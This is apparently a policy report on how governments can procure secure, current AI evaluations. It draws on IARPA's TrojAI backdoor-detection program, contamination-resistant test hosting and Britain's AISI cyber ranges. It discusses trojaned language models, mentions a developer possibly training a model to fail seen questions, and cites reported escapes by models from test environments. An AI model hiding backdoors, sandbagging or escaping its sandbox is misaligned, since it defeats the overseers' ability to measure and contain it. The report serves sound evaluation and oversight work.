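A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone hides in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because attackers choose triggers that rarely come up in normal use.

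IARPA paid teams to build detectors, which are programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA announced the program in February 2019, published the solicitation that May and started work in 2020. It had planned a two-year effort, but in 2022 it added a second phase to cover more kinds of models and to try to remove trojans. The last test sets date from late 2024.

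The lead performers were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International. NIST ran the tests and built the test models with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

The examiners built 19,264 models for the program and planted trojans in about half of them. The smallest were simple networks that sorted PDF files into safe and malicious, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The examiners also had about 28,000 models they didn't use, some because they weren't accurate enough and some because they weren't needed. A buyer should expect to build many more test items than it uses.

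### How the secret tests worked

IARPA divided the program into rounds, each on one kind of model. Most rounds had three sets of models. The table compares an early round on image classification with a later one on language models. The counts come from the final report and from *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, NIST's description of the later round.

| Set | Who could see it | Purpose | June 2020, images | April 2024, language |
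|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anyone | Building and practicing with detectors | 1,000 | 2 |
| Test | Examiners only | Official scores | 100 | 12 |
| Holdout | Examiners only | Checking whether detectors had adapted to the test set | 100 | None |

The training sets shrank partly because language models are expensive to build and partly because IARPA wanted detectors that would work when a user had few training examples.

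To enter, a team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file and uploaded it. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes and copied each one to a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system. It then disconnected that machine from the network, and the detector examined the secret models without help from its authors. In the April 2024 round, the detector had 30 minutes per model.

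Without a network connection, a detector could not send the secret models to its authors. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running other people's code on government computers. According to Reese and colleagues, sending the test models to the teams would have been easier for everyone, but people might then have solved the problem by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic detectors.

Research software often crashes when its author isn't there to look after it, so NIST ran a small debugging server with a few of the public models, where teams could find such problems quickly. Such a server is a cheap way to avoid the confusion in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where it was hard to tell a crash from a lack of skill.

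Teams could submit a detector to the official test roughly every 12 hours. Some limit was necessary because repeated attempts can gradually reveal a secret test set, even if nobody sees any of its items. Suppose a team submits 60 detectors in a month, and each one guesses at random on 100 models. A typical detector will get about 50 right, but the best of the 60 will probably get about 62. By keeping that detector and making small changes to it, the team can continue to improve its score without learning anything about trojans.

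A separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was much stricter. In its final phase, the organizers allowed each team only five submissions in total and hid the scores. A team guessing at random would typically get about 56 right on the best of its five submissions. TrojAI's rule was looser because IARPA wanted teams to learn from their results. IARPA published every score on a leaderboard and let outside researchers enter, though fewer took part than it had hoped. A government that wants a final verdict on a model has less reason to give feedback and should copy the stricter rule.

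NIST also sent teams the logs from their runs. In principle, a dishonest team could have written a detector that copied details of the secret models into its log. A buyer should decide in advance what a log may contain and check each one before releasing it.

### Scoring the detectors

TrojAI at first judged detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a measure of how good their probabilities were. If a detector assigns the correct answer a probability of p, its loss on that model is −ln(p), and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 50 percent has a loss of about 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half that, about 0.345.

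Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. If a detector gives a clean model a 90 percent chance of having a trojan, the loss is 2.3. At 100 percent, the loss is infinite. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers instead of improving their detectors.

The program later made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main measure. The curve shows how many trojaned models a detector catches, and how many clean models it wrongly flags, as the user moves the cutoff for raising an alarm. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

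For example, suppose a detector gives these probabilities to six models:

| Model | Trojaned | Trojaned | Trojaned | Clean | Clean | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a trojan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model has the higher probability in eight of them. In the ninth, the trojaned model has 0.4 and the clean one has 0.6. The ROC-AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

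If the detector divides all its probabilities by ten, their order stays the same, so the ROC-AUC is still 0.89. But the average cross-entropy rises from about 0.48 to 1.40, because the detector now gives every trojaned model at most a 10% probability of being trojaned.

In one round on malware detection, a detector from the International Computer Science Institute had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than predicting a 50 percent probability every time.

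A buyer needs both measures. ROC-AUC shows whether a detector can distinguish the two kinds of model. But an agency that has bought a single model has nothing to rank it against, so it needs a probability it can trust, or at least a tested cutoff.

Neither measure shows how many alarms would be false in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. In a test set that is half trojaned, like most of TrojAI's, 90 percent of the detector's alarms are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 purchased models have trojans, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

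For the second phase, the examiners needed to score how well teams removed trojans. Because a team could remove any trojan by wrecking the model, the examiners multiplied the share of the trojan's effect that a repair removed by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that survived. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Reliable removal remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues.

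### Where the detectors failed

The examiners checked for overfitting by running detectors from each of three image rounds (Rounds 2, 3 and 4, held from August 2020 to February 2021) on models from the other two. The detectors generally did worse outside their own round. For example, one from a team led by ARM did well in Round 3 but poorly on the models from Rounds 2 and 4. Another team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved on other rounds' models with each round, so experience with more kinds of models seems to have helped.

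The examiners also compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout sets from Round 4. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both secret sets, which suggests the detectors had partly memorized the public examples. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and met the target.

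Scores on the test set were not clearly better than scores on the holdout set. This suggests that teams learned little about the test set from repeated attempts, so the limit on submissions may have been strict enough. The first round had a similar result. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that several teams had also met the target on the holdout set.

There was at least one close call, however. In notes published with its code, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers gave these cross-entropy scores:

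| Round | Test set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The Round 2 detector met the target of 0.345 on the test set and missed it on the holdout set. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but an examiner without a holdout set would have recorded a clear success.

Even a large secret test set covers few of the possible cases. The examiners estimated that the settings they could vary in Round 4 allowed for about 900 million different models, and they analyzed around 300. A detector can do well on such a sample and still fail on a combination of settings that the sample didn't include.

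**False alarms from natural flaws.** Clean models can have weaknesses that look like trojans. If all the cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who noticed this could exploit it. In most of the first ten rounds, at least half the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. IARPA moved from Round 2 to Round 3 partly because of concerns about false positives, according to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020).

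The Applied Physics Laboratory looked for traits that these clean models shared. Many had gone through more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of them were trained on the same data set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible data sets. But the pattern varied between rounds, and the laboratory did not establish that either factor caused the false alarms, or even that all these models had real flaws.

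An evaluator of frontier models can make the same kind of mistake, such as concluding that a model is hiding a skill when the model is just unreliable. The buyer should include plenty of ordinary models in any check of its evaluators to learn how often they raise false alarms.

In the April 2024 round, the examiners used a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. Detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. When the Software Engineering Institute then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the detectors' results varied widely, and one did about as well as random guessing.

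Some of this variation may be luck, since there were so few models. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors' ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the trojans were weaker. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so a detector that finds only reliable trojans could miss some that are still useful to the attacker.

A government that tests its evaluators on models with a planted skill should therefore include some models that show the skill only occasionally. It should also avoid making all the test models from one original model. TrojAI's examiners trained models from scratch where they could, because detectors found trojans much more easily when they could compare a model with the clean original.

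Using several teams helped with some of these problems. In Round 3, the examiners combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross-entropy loss of about 0.15. Combining only one team's detectors gave a loss at least 0.08 higher. The teams had made different mistakes, so combining their detectors could partly correct for them.

### What six out of six proves

The secret test set in the April 2024 round had 12 models, half of them with trojans. A ROC-AUC of 1 means that some cutoff would have caught all six without a false alarm, but six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the detector would miss a trojan.

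A detector with a true miss rate of m has a (1 − m)⁶ chance of finding all six trojans. With a miss rate of 39 percent, that chance is 0.61⁶, or about 5 percent. A perfect result can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 39 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

| Planted cases, all found | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |
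| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The result does show that the detector did better than chance. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so ranking them at random would have had a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score.

The figures in the table also assume that future cases will be like the planted ones. A detector that found 299 strong trojans could still miss most weak ones. A buyer with money for 60 planted cases should probably spread them over several levels of difficulty and accept a wider margin of error at each level.

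### Where to run a test of a frontier model

In TrojAI, the secret material stayed on NIST's computers, and the performers sent their software there. This is harder to arrange for frontier models. A developer rarely shares a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because they are expensive to produce and dangerous if misused. The evaluator may therefore have to send the test items to the developer's systems.

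Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that testing a model through its developer's ordinary interface shows the developer every test question in plain text. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work that found contamination raises scores more in larger models.

A government has four main options, and it can combine some of them:

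| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who could see the test items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government hosting | Government computers | The government and its evaluator | The developer must hand over the weights |
| Developer hosting with limits on logging | The developer's computers | The developer, if it breaks or forgets its promise | The government can't easily check that nothing was kept |
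| Secure enclave | A machine that neither side can look into | The evaluator | New and complicated; both sides must trust the hardware |
| Single-use items | Anywhere | Possibly the developer, but only after the items have served their purpose | Writing new items is expensive |

**Government hosting** is the obvious choice for models that anyone can download. The government can run as many tests as it likes, train the model further to elicit more of its capabilities, and keep every test item secret. For a closed model, it would need the developer's consent or a legal power to demand the weights. It would also need enough computing power to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft.

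NIST is building a general service of this kind, separate from its AI testing center's work on dangerous capabilities. In a road map from July, NIST (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Organizations supply a private data set and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with the developers' names.

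AITE began with three tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, models must interpret 641 measurements of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), review 10,000 images of genetic data, and recognize emergencies in 3,000 pictures. At launch, NIST had results for only one model, an open-source example. It plans to expand AITE to hundreds of tests in four phases.

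On the quantum dot test, that model had a mean squared error of 0.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30, according to NIST's *AITE Test Results*. The model had to give probabilities for three possible states. Assuming each image has one correct state, a model that gave all three an equal chance would score 0.22 if NIST averages the errors over the states, which is better than the example model, or 0.67 if NIST adds them up, which is much worse. NIST should publish this equal-chance score next to the model's.

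A government could use the design of NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to test for dangerous capabilities, but probably not AITE itself. NIST promises to protect submissions as "controlled unclassified information", which is not enough for a classified benchmark. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects an alarming score can decline to take part.

**Developer hosting** is easier to arrange. The government sends its questions to the developer's computers, and the developer agrees not to store them or train on them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements have long kept outside tests confidential. They worry that the government has to trust the developer, and that even an honest developer can accidentally leak data into training. For example, a system that records suspicious requests might save the questions the government most wants to protect.

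The contract should cover every system that could keep a copy of the test items, including misuse monitoring and backup systems. It should name the few employees who may see the items and require the developer to report any accidental copy within days. The developer should also commit to one version of the model before the first question arrives, so that it can't adjust the model during the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes this rule for a sealed exam for language models.

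The government can keep some of the test material on its own computers. *DEP* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps the answers and the scoring software on the examiner's server. A developer that kept the questions would have to work out the answers itself. This protects a chemistry test only modestly, because a developer can hire chemists. It works better for hacking tasks, where the model could connect to a simulated network hosted by the government. The developer would see the model's commands and the network's replies, but not the security flaws the model never found.

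That connection must reach only the simulated network. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. TrojAI's examiners cut off network access mainly to prevent leaks and protect their own computers, but an evaluator of AI agents also has to protect other people's computers.

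**A secure enclave** lets the developer keep its model secret and the evaluator keep its questions secret. It is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator each request a signed fingerprint of the software the machine is running and check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then loads the model, and the evaluator loads the questions. The machine runs the test, releases only the results both sides have approved, and shuts down.

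Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and evaluated the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required, so the main obstacles were legal agreements and reviewing each other's code.

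The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The model depended on some of Google's private code, which AVERI could not fully inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and helped verify the machine's fingerprint, and many of the paper's authors work at Google. The next step is a larger model, which would have to run across many encrypted machines. A government could reduce its dependence on the developer by using another company's cloud and having its own experts verify the software.

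The enclave is promising for written biology or chemistry questions, which are short and very sensitive. Hacking tasks would be harder to run there, because the simulated networks would have to be inside the enclave too.

With **single-use items**, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer. It assumes that the developer will eventually learn whatever it has processed, so it uses each item only once. *LLM Olympiad* proposes keeping tasks secret until the exam and publishing them afterward so that others can check the results. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds new tests from scientific papers published in a recent six-month period, for example by removing part of a text and asking the model to fill the gap. Because this method is automatic, new items take little effort to produce.

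Dangerous-capability tests are harder to replace. The government can't publish hazardous questions after using them, and good ones are expensive because experts have to write them. For hacking tasks, the supplier can change a network's layout and flaws, though a model may still recognize the general pattern if the changes are small.

The government can save money by retiring items separately for each developer. Suppose it tests three models a year from each of four developers, with 100 items per test. It would need 1,200 items a year if it never used an item twice, but only 300 if it just avoided giving the same developer an item twice. It could also compare the four developers on the same questions. This works as long as the developers don't share the items with each other, so the contracts should forbid sharing.

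For a closed model, a sensible plan is to use developer hosting for most items and an enclave for the most hazardous ones, if the developer agrees. The government should also keep a holdout set that it has never sent to any developer.

### Compare old items with fresh ones

The holdout set can reveal a leak after the fact. The supplier writes 200 items and randomly divides them into two sets of 100, so the sets are about equally hard. The government tests a developer's current model on the first set and the developer's next model on both.

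Suppose the new model solves 62 percent of the old items and 45 percent of the fresh ones. The gap is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 14. That is fairly good evidence that the old items leaked or that the developer trained on something very similar. A 10-point gap would be within the margin of error, so it could be due to chance. With the 17-point gap, the government should use the 45 percent figure, retire the old set and ask the developer what happened.

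A lower score on the old items than on the fresh ones would be more worrying. If the model solved 30 percent of the old items and 50 percent of the fresh ones, the developer might have trained it to fail the questions it had seen. The cause could also be innocent, such as new safeguards that happened to block those questions. The evaluator should read the logs to see whether the model refused, made unusual mistakes or ran out of time.

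After each comparison, the holdout set can't be reused for that developer, because the fresh items have been on its computers. The contract should pay for a new holdout set before every major test, and the supplier should divide all the new items at random each time. If the supplier saved its latest ideas for the holdout set, the fresh items might be harder than the old ones, which would make an honest developer appear to have cheated.

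## Run the work in rounds and replace tests that models outgrow

Fresh items protect a test against leaks, but they don't help if new models improve enough to solve nearly every item, old or fresh. The test can then no longer distinguish between the models, and a government with a long contract may have to keep paying for more items of the same kind.

Research agencies limit this risk by dividing a program into phases. At the end of each phase, the agency decides whether to pay for the next one and which teams to keep. IARPA kept only one of five teams after two years of ACE, its forecasting tournament. Phases also let an agency change a program's subject, as IARPA did when it moved TrojAI from image classifiers to language models.

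### What SCITE's teams had to achieve

IARPA's *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) Program* (2015) sets out an unusually clear schedule. The program aimed to detect people who misuse trusted access, for example to spy on their employer. Some teams would develop "active indicators", which provoke a spy into behaving differently from an honest employee. For example, a system might hint that someone could notice certain file searches. A spy might then stop searching, while an honest employee would probably ignore the hint. Other teams would forecast how well an organization's whole detection system worked.

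IARPA published the call on 18 June 2015, wanted proposals by 10 August and planned to start in December. It committed to one year of funding, with two more as options. These were the main targets:

| Month | Spies who react to an indicator | Honest users who react | Reactions that the software detects | Forecast ranges that contain the true value | Average width of those ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
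| 6 | 20% | Under 4% | 20% | No target | No target |
| 12 | 30% | Under 6% | 40% | 40–80% | ±25 points |
| 18 | 30% | Under 3% | 40% | 45–75% | ±20 points |
| 24 | 40% | Under 4% | 60% | 45–75% | ±20 points |
| 30 | 40% | Under 2% | 60% | 50–70% | ±15 points |
| 36 | 50% | Under 2.5% | 80% | 50–70% | ±15 points |

IARPA set the limit for honest users as a fraction of the rate for spies, starting at a fifth and ending at a twentieth. The table gives the limit for a team that only just meets the target for spies. The last two columns apply to the forecasting teams, which had to give ranges they expected to be right 60 percent of the time. IARPA needed both targets because a team could easily have widened its ranges to get the right share of hits.

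IARPA would not invite a team to continue if it made too little progress or only slightly improved on existing methods. Missing a target didn't automatically end a team's participation, though, and a team that met every target could still lose its funding if the agency's budget or priorities changed. IARPA could also end a team's work on one of the two problems and let it continue on the other.

The schedule was flawed because IARPA planned to announce in month 11 which teams would continue, but the forecasting teams' first numerical targets fell in month 12. IARPA would have had some earlier forecasts to judge by, but a buyer should still leave a few weeks between the last scored test and the decision, and pay suppliers during the gap so that they don't lose their staff.

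The forecasting work also had a faster cycle that evaluation buyers could copy. Every three months, IARPA would give the teams new problems based on real detection systems. Teams had two weeks to request more information, and the government had two weeks to provide it. The teams then had a month to make forecasts and would learn within a week how accurate the forecasts were. The problems grew from 2 threat types and 10 detectors to 40 threat types and 400 detectors, so the test became harder on a schedule everyone knew.

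A buyer of evaluations can't copy the pass marks, however. In SCITE, a low score meant that a team's method worked badly. In an evaluation, a low score may be a correct finding about a weak model, and suppliers that lose contracts for reporting low scores will learn to report high ones. The go/no-go decision should depend on measures of the supplier's own work, such as whether human experts can complete its tasks, whether a second team can reproduce its results, and whether it elicits better performance from models than other suppliers do.

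Setting the difficulty of a test three years ahead is also hard. In November 2025, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over three years, the first rate would make the tasks about 23 times as long, and the second about 200 times. AISI warns that its trend isn't a prediction, and two models have since clearly exceeded even the faster rate.

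### How quickly models beat Britain's cyber ranges

The first of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network with weak defenses. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had completed both.

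AISI warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they no longer distinguished the most capable models. It then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time AISI used it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

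| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful runs |
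| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Headlines about a network falling in five hours refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

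The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools but no passwords for the company's network. Their goal was to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions that the public uses.
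- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' defenses against password theft because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

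The router mistake is the most serious of these for anyone who wants to know whether a model can get in from outside, because AISI in effect tested what a model can do once an attacker has a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake doesn't explain the difference between the models. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

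Other features may have made the range harder than a real network. It was small and had no cloud services or human users, so attackers had fewer ways in. AISI also thinks better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results.

Even with these limits, the result is strong evidence of what the models can do. AISI concluded that it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify for that rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

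Zero Energy also shows a problem with very hard tests. Because AISI hadn't planted a way in, it couldn't be sure in advance that one existed. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might not have known whether the model failed because it was weak or because the task was impossible.

Success rates on the range no longer distinguish the best models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra took well under half the time GPT-6 Astra did, at well under half the cost. A contract should therefore require time and cost figures for every run.

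### How long it takes to place an order

Agencies know their usual process is slow. SCITE was to start about six months after its call. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) promised "lean, agile programs" under the Emerging Technology Accelerator, the agency's faster route for 2026. IARPA briefed bidders on 7 January and opened the call on 29 April, but did not commit to how soon after the call it would make awards.

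The call doesn't look much faster so far. HigherGov's *Doi-Eta-Fy26-30* (2026), a listing on a site that tracks federal contracts, gives a nominal deadline of 30 June, 62 days after the call opened. SCITE gave bidders 53 days. The comparison is rough because the listing's dates were flexible and bidders began with a short white paper instead of a full proposal. Any time saved would have to come mainly from choosing winners and signing agreements faster, or from shorter projects.

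IARPA assesses pitches to its Solutions Marketplace every 30 days, but an award takes longer because an approved supplier still has to negotiate a contract.

DARPA (2024) made a firmer promise in a microelectronics program. It published one general call that stayed open for a year, announced small topics under it, and committed to making awards within 120 days of each announcement. That is a useful target for a government that needs a new kind of test, but it is still too slow for testing a model that comes out next month.

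### Contract terms that keep a test current

Orders under a framework agreement can start much sooner. The government chooses one or more suppliers and settles prices, security rules and ownership once. It then requests each piece of work through a short task order, such as one for 20 new hacking tasks in three months. The European Commission's three-year contract for weapons tests allows some orders on demand. A government should keep most of its budget for later task orders, because it can't know at the start which tests it will need.

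The supplier should also keep a reserve of items that current models cannot solve. At least one human expert should complete each item first, to show that it is possible. An item may be hard because it tests a different skill, not just because it takes longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all of the company's short challenges on network attacks and on finding flaws, but only 52 percent of those on evading detection, up from 51 percent for the previous model. A buyer would have learned almost nothing new from more network challenges, but could still have used the evasion challenges to measure progress.

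Some tests need replacing on a schedule, even if scores are still low. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on it. The model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The post treats the gap as a sign that the old test was too easy. Some of the gap may also come from memory, since the model's training data could have included descriptions of the older flaws. The buyer would want the newer version in either case.

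Finally, the contract should state a score at which the test stops being the main measure of new models. Suppose a government has 60 networks and sets this score at 90 percent. Once a model scores above 90 percent, even a perfect successor would improve by less than 10 points, which could be hard to distinguish from luck.

The government has to order the replacement well before then. If scores rise by about 11 points a month and a new test takes five months to build, it should place the order when a model reaches about 34 percent:

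90 − (5 × 11.25) = about 34.

This calculation assumes steady progress, which may not happen. On Zero Energy, success went from zero to 100 percent between two of the models tested. Counting completed steps can give an earlier warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, so AISI could see that models were getting close. The contract should also set a date for ordering new items regardless of the scores.

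### A 20-month test and eight months of progress

Suppose the water ministry orders 60 simulated networks and receives them all after 20 months, about as long as CAISSI and Scale AI took to produce their first benchmark. No model can take over any of the planned networks when the ministry signs the contract, but eight months later the best one available can take over 90 percent of them. That is fast but plausible, since AISI's April and December reports were only eight months apart.

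The ministry could instead order the same number of networks in three rounds of 20. The table assumes that success rates rise evenly over the eight months.

| Month | Best model's true success rate | One large order | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The supplier starts work | The supplier starts on 20 networks |
| 3 | 34% | No results | The model takes over 7 of 20; the ministry orders a harder set |
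| 5 | 56% | No results | A second set arrives; a newer model takes over 22 of 40 |
| 8 | 90% | No results | The harder set arrives, with staff watching for attacks |
| 20 | At least 90% | All 60 networks arrive; the model takes over nearly all of them | The ministry is several rounds further on |

The ministry had decided to act at 30 percent, and the best model passed that level before the end of month 3. With one large order, the ministry learns this about 17 months late. It also can't tell when the danger arose or which of the latest models is the most capable.

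With three rounds, the ministry gets a first warning in month 3. The result is 7 out of 20, or 35 percent, but the margin of error is about 21 points, so the ministry might reasonably wait for more evidence. By month 5 the result is 22 out of 40, or 55 percent, with a margin of about 15 points. The true rate is now almost certainly above 30 percent, so the ministry can respond as planned.

The ministry should therefore have signed a framework agreement, ordered 20 networks for delivery within three months and another 20 two months later, and left the third order open until it had the first results. It should have paid the supplier to keep a small team available between orders.

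Three months is a tight deadline. AISI needed five to build one well-defended range, so the first 20 networks would probably have to be variations on an existing design, perhaps borrowed from another government. Three deliveries also require three rounds of checking and legal approval. But even if the extra cost cut the order to 50 networks, the ministry would be better off than with 60 that arrived a year after models had outgrown them.

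### Can results from different rounds be compared?

The main argument against changing tests is that results from different years can no longer be compared. If one model takes control of 60 percent of last year's networks and another takes control of 40 percent of this year's, nobody can tell which is more capable. New tests also introduce new mistakes, such as the router error in Zero Energy, whereas evaluators have had time to find the faults in old tests.

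AISI accepts a less realistic test to keep its results comparable. It could estimate doubling times only because it kept the same tasks, simple scaffold and limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the time horizon cannot be calculated. Even with it, two models had nearly perfect scores on the longest tasks by May.

A government can keep a stable set of tasks to measure trends and use a changing set, with generous budgets, to find out how dangerous the latest model is. It can link the rounds through tasks they share. Suppose the old model gained control of half of 40 networks, and the new model gains control of 75 percent of the same networks and 30 percent of a harder set that the old model never tried. On the shared networks, the old model's odds were 1 to 1 and the new model's are 3 to 1, which is three times as good. On the harder set, the new model's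 odds are 3 to 7. Dividing by three gives 1 to 7 for the old model, so it would probably have gained control of about 12.5 percent of the harder networks.

Exam boards use more elaborate versions of this method. The method works only if both sets of networks test the same skill. If the harder networks add security staff, a model that is good at breaking in but bad at hiding may do much worse than the calculation suggests. The shared networks also have to be of medium difficulty, because if both models always take over a network, it can't be used to measure the difference between the models.

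Reusing items risks the leaks described earlier. The government can reduce that risk by repeating models from round to round instead of items. It could download an open model, keep an exact copy on its own computers and test it in every round. This copy never changes and sends nothing to its developer, so a lower score in a new round means that the items are harder. AISI did something similar with closed models when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy alongside its successors.

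Retired tests are still useful for evaluating open models. An AISI analysis found that open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Their safeguards are also easy to bypass. A government can therefore use an old test to learn when a dangerous skill has become available to anyone who can download a model. Running an existing test costs little. At the median cost, a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000.

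Changing the test could also let officials avoid an unwelcome decision. If the ministry has promised to act at 30 percent, it could order harder networks whenever a model gets close, and the score would fall. It should therefore tie the promise to the original networks, which represent small water companies, because a harder test doesn't make those companies safer. Once a model passes the threshold, the ministry should act, and use the harder networks to find out whether larger, better-defended companies are in danger too.

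## Report results so that someone can act on them

A ministry that has promised to act when a model passes a threshold needs someone who receives the result and has the power to act on it. Otherwise, an accurate evaluation may change nothing. IARPA had this problem with ACE, its forecasting tournament. The winning methods worked well, but the intelligence agencies hardly used them.

### Accurate forecasts that few analysts cited

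In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) tried to find out why. They studied ACE and the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, the internal market used as a benchmark for ACE's volunteers in earlier comparisons.

IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched a prediction market on a classified network in 2010. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, but one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market.

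To become part of regular work, the market needed a transition partner, an office that would take it over and get its forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, took on this role and later handed the market back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

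ACE's methods did no better. The agencies circulated the winning team's training materials, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to put forecasts from its polls into a finished report.

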